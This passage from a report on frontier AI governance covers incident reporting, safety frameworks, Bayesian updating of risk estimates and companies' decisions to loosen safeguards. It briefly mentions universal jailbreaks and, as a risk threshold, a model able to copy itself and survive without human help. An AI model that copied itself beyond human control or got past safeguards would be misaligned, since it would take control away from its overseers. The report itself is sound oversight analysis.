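Companies must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the European code, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases as well as in their own records.

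California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The duty to explain changes may matter more than the fine, because a company that promises little in its framework has little to violate.

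Regulators also need to keep up with developments in AI. The experts who led the drafting of the European code wanted it reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. In a 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, and they recommended a dedicated unit to do so.

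### Dangers that appear after release

The procedures above work best for dangers that an assessor has already listed. Other dangers may become apparent only once many people are using a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare for these as they would for other emergencies, with a range of possible corrections up to shutting a model down.

By late 2025, few companies had promised to look systematically for previously unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify such risks. Their frameworks concentrated on familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not set out a process for detecting new threats.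 A company without such a process may miss a new form of misuse even if it correctly finds that the risks on its list have not changed.

The evaluators also wanted companies to keep checking that their safeguards work, because new tools and attack methods can defeat a safeguard even if the model hasn't changed. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. If a company doesn't log its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just lowered its standards.

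The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built over decades. But a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The scores measure written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. They also predate several of the rules described above. For example, OpenAI now commits to publishing a log of material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* and the reasons for them.

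Researchers have also neglected the subject. Ziosi and colleagues list monitoring and review as standard parts of risk management, but leave them out of their survey of open problems to keep the survey manageable.

### How far one result should move an estimate

When new evidence arrives, the assessor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to change the estimate. This requires judging how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real and how likely it would be if it were not.

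In an invented example, experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices material uplift. Researchers then run a trial that has a 60% chance of detecting the uplift if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. It is easier to interpret the result by considering 1,000 models for which the experts would have given the same 10% estimate.

| | Real uplift | No uplift | Total |
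|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports uplift | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Trial finds nothing | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the trial finds nothing, the model is one of the 895 in the second row, of which 40 give real uplift. The chance has fallen from 10% to 40 ÷ 895, or about 4.5%. As a formula:

*new chance = (starting chance × chance of this result if the uplift is real) ÷ overall chance of this result*

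With the numbers from the example, the revised estimate is (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 4.5%. This is less than half the original 10%, but it isn't zero because the trial would miss real uplift 40% of the time. A weaker trial would lower the estimate less. The large laboratory trial of 2025, for example, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the trial in the example had the same chance of detecting real uplift, the estimate would fall only to about 7%.

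The developer then releases a more capable successor. The 4.5% figure is about the old model, so the experts need a new starting estimate, which they might base on the successor's test scores, its tools and what the first trial showed about the difficulty of the work. Suppose they settle on 15%, and the same kind of trial then finds uplift. Of 1,000 such models, 150 would give real uplift, and the trial would detect it in 90. It would also give false alarms for an average of 42.5 of the other 850. The chance that the uplift is real is therefore 90 ÷ 132.5, or about 68%.

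If the experts had carried over the old figure of 4.5%, the same positive trial would have raised it only to about 36%. The final estimate depends heavily on the starting estimate, which is a matter of judgement, so assessors should record the starting estimate and their reasons for it before the trial begins. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the final estimate can adjust the starting one until the outcome looks acceptable.

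### Whether reassurance needs stronger evidence

Companies often raise an estimate on weak evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion "last night", based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra met the threshold. The first announcement gave the company and the public over three weeks' more warning than they would have had if OpenAI had waited for confirmation. However, this one case does not show how often such early warnings are correct.

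It is less obvious whether a company should need stronger evidence to lower an estimate. To some extent, the arithmetic already makes an estimate harder to lower than to raise. In the example, a positive trial multiplies the odds of real uplift by 12 (60% ÷ 5%), while a trial that finds nothing multiplies them by about 0.42 (40% ÷ 95%). After the successor's positive result, three trials would have to find nothing to bring the chance back below 15%. More could be needed if the trials' errors are not independent. For example, if all three used the same unsuitable task, they could all miss the same uplift.

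The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose removing a necessary safeguard does 20 times as much harm as keeping an unnecessary one. The company should then keep the safeguard as long as the chance of material uplift is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The first model's 4.5% is just below that level, so the company could relax its safeguards. If the experts had started from 11% instead of 10%, the trial would have lowered their estimate to 4.9%, and the company should have kept the safeguards. When the result is this close, the company should run another trial.

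On this reasoning, the same cut-off applies to tightening and loosening safeguards, and it is low because lacking a needed safeguard is much worse than keeping an unneeded one. In practice, there are still reasons to require stronger evidence for loosening. The company saves money by loosening, so its judgement is more likely to err in that direction, and some harms are irreversible. To address these problems, a company could have outsiders review any decision to relax a safeguard, and relax it only when the risk estimate is well below the cut-off. That margin would also keep the company from changing its safeguards after every small piece of new evidence.

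Never loosening safeguards would be a mistake, however. If a company tested 20 harmless models with the trial in the example, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and the safeguards added in response would be permanent. They would hinder people such as the biologists whose work Anthropic's filters blocked before the company loosened them.

Anthropic's log of changes to its policy documents two other cases. In one, the original policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. Reaching that level would now prompt more tests and faster preparation instead. The company explained that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were.

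The other change came in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections. The security standard for such models had required protection against all insiders except employees controlled by a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so protecting against them would not much affect the risk.

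That is an argument about marginal risk. It is plausible for misuse by many people at once, but less convincing for a single capable group that obtains a stolen copy. The timing was also awkward, because the company narrowed the standard just as it first had to meet it. OpenAI had loosened a more basic rule a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

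Anthropic published its reasons, so outsiders can examine them. But its log does not include any observation that would lead the company to restore the protection against insiders. An attempted theft by an employee at any AI company would be an obvious candidate.
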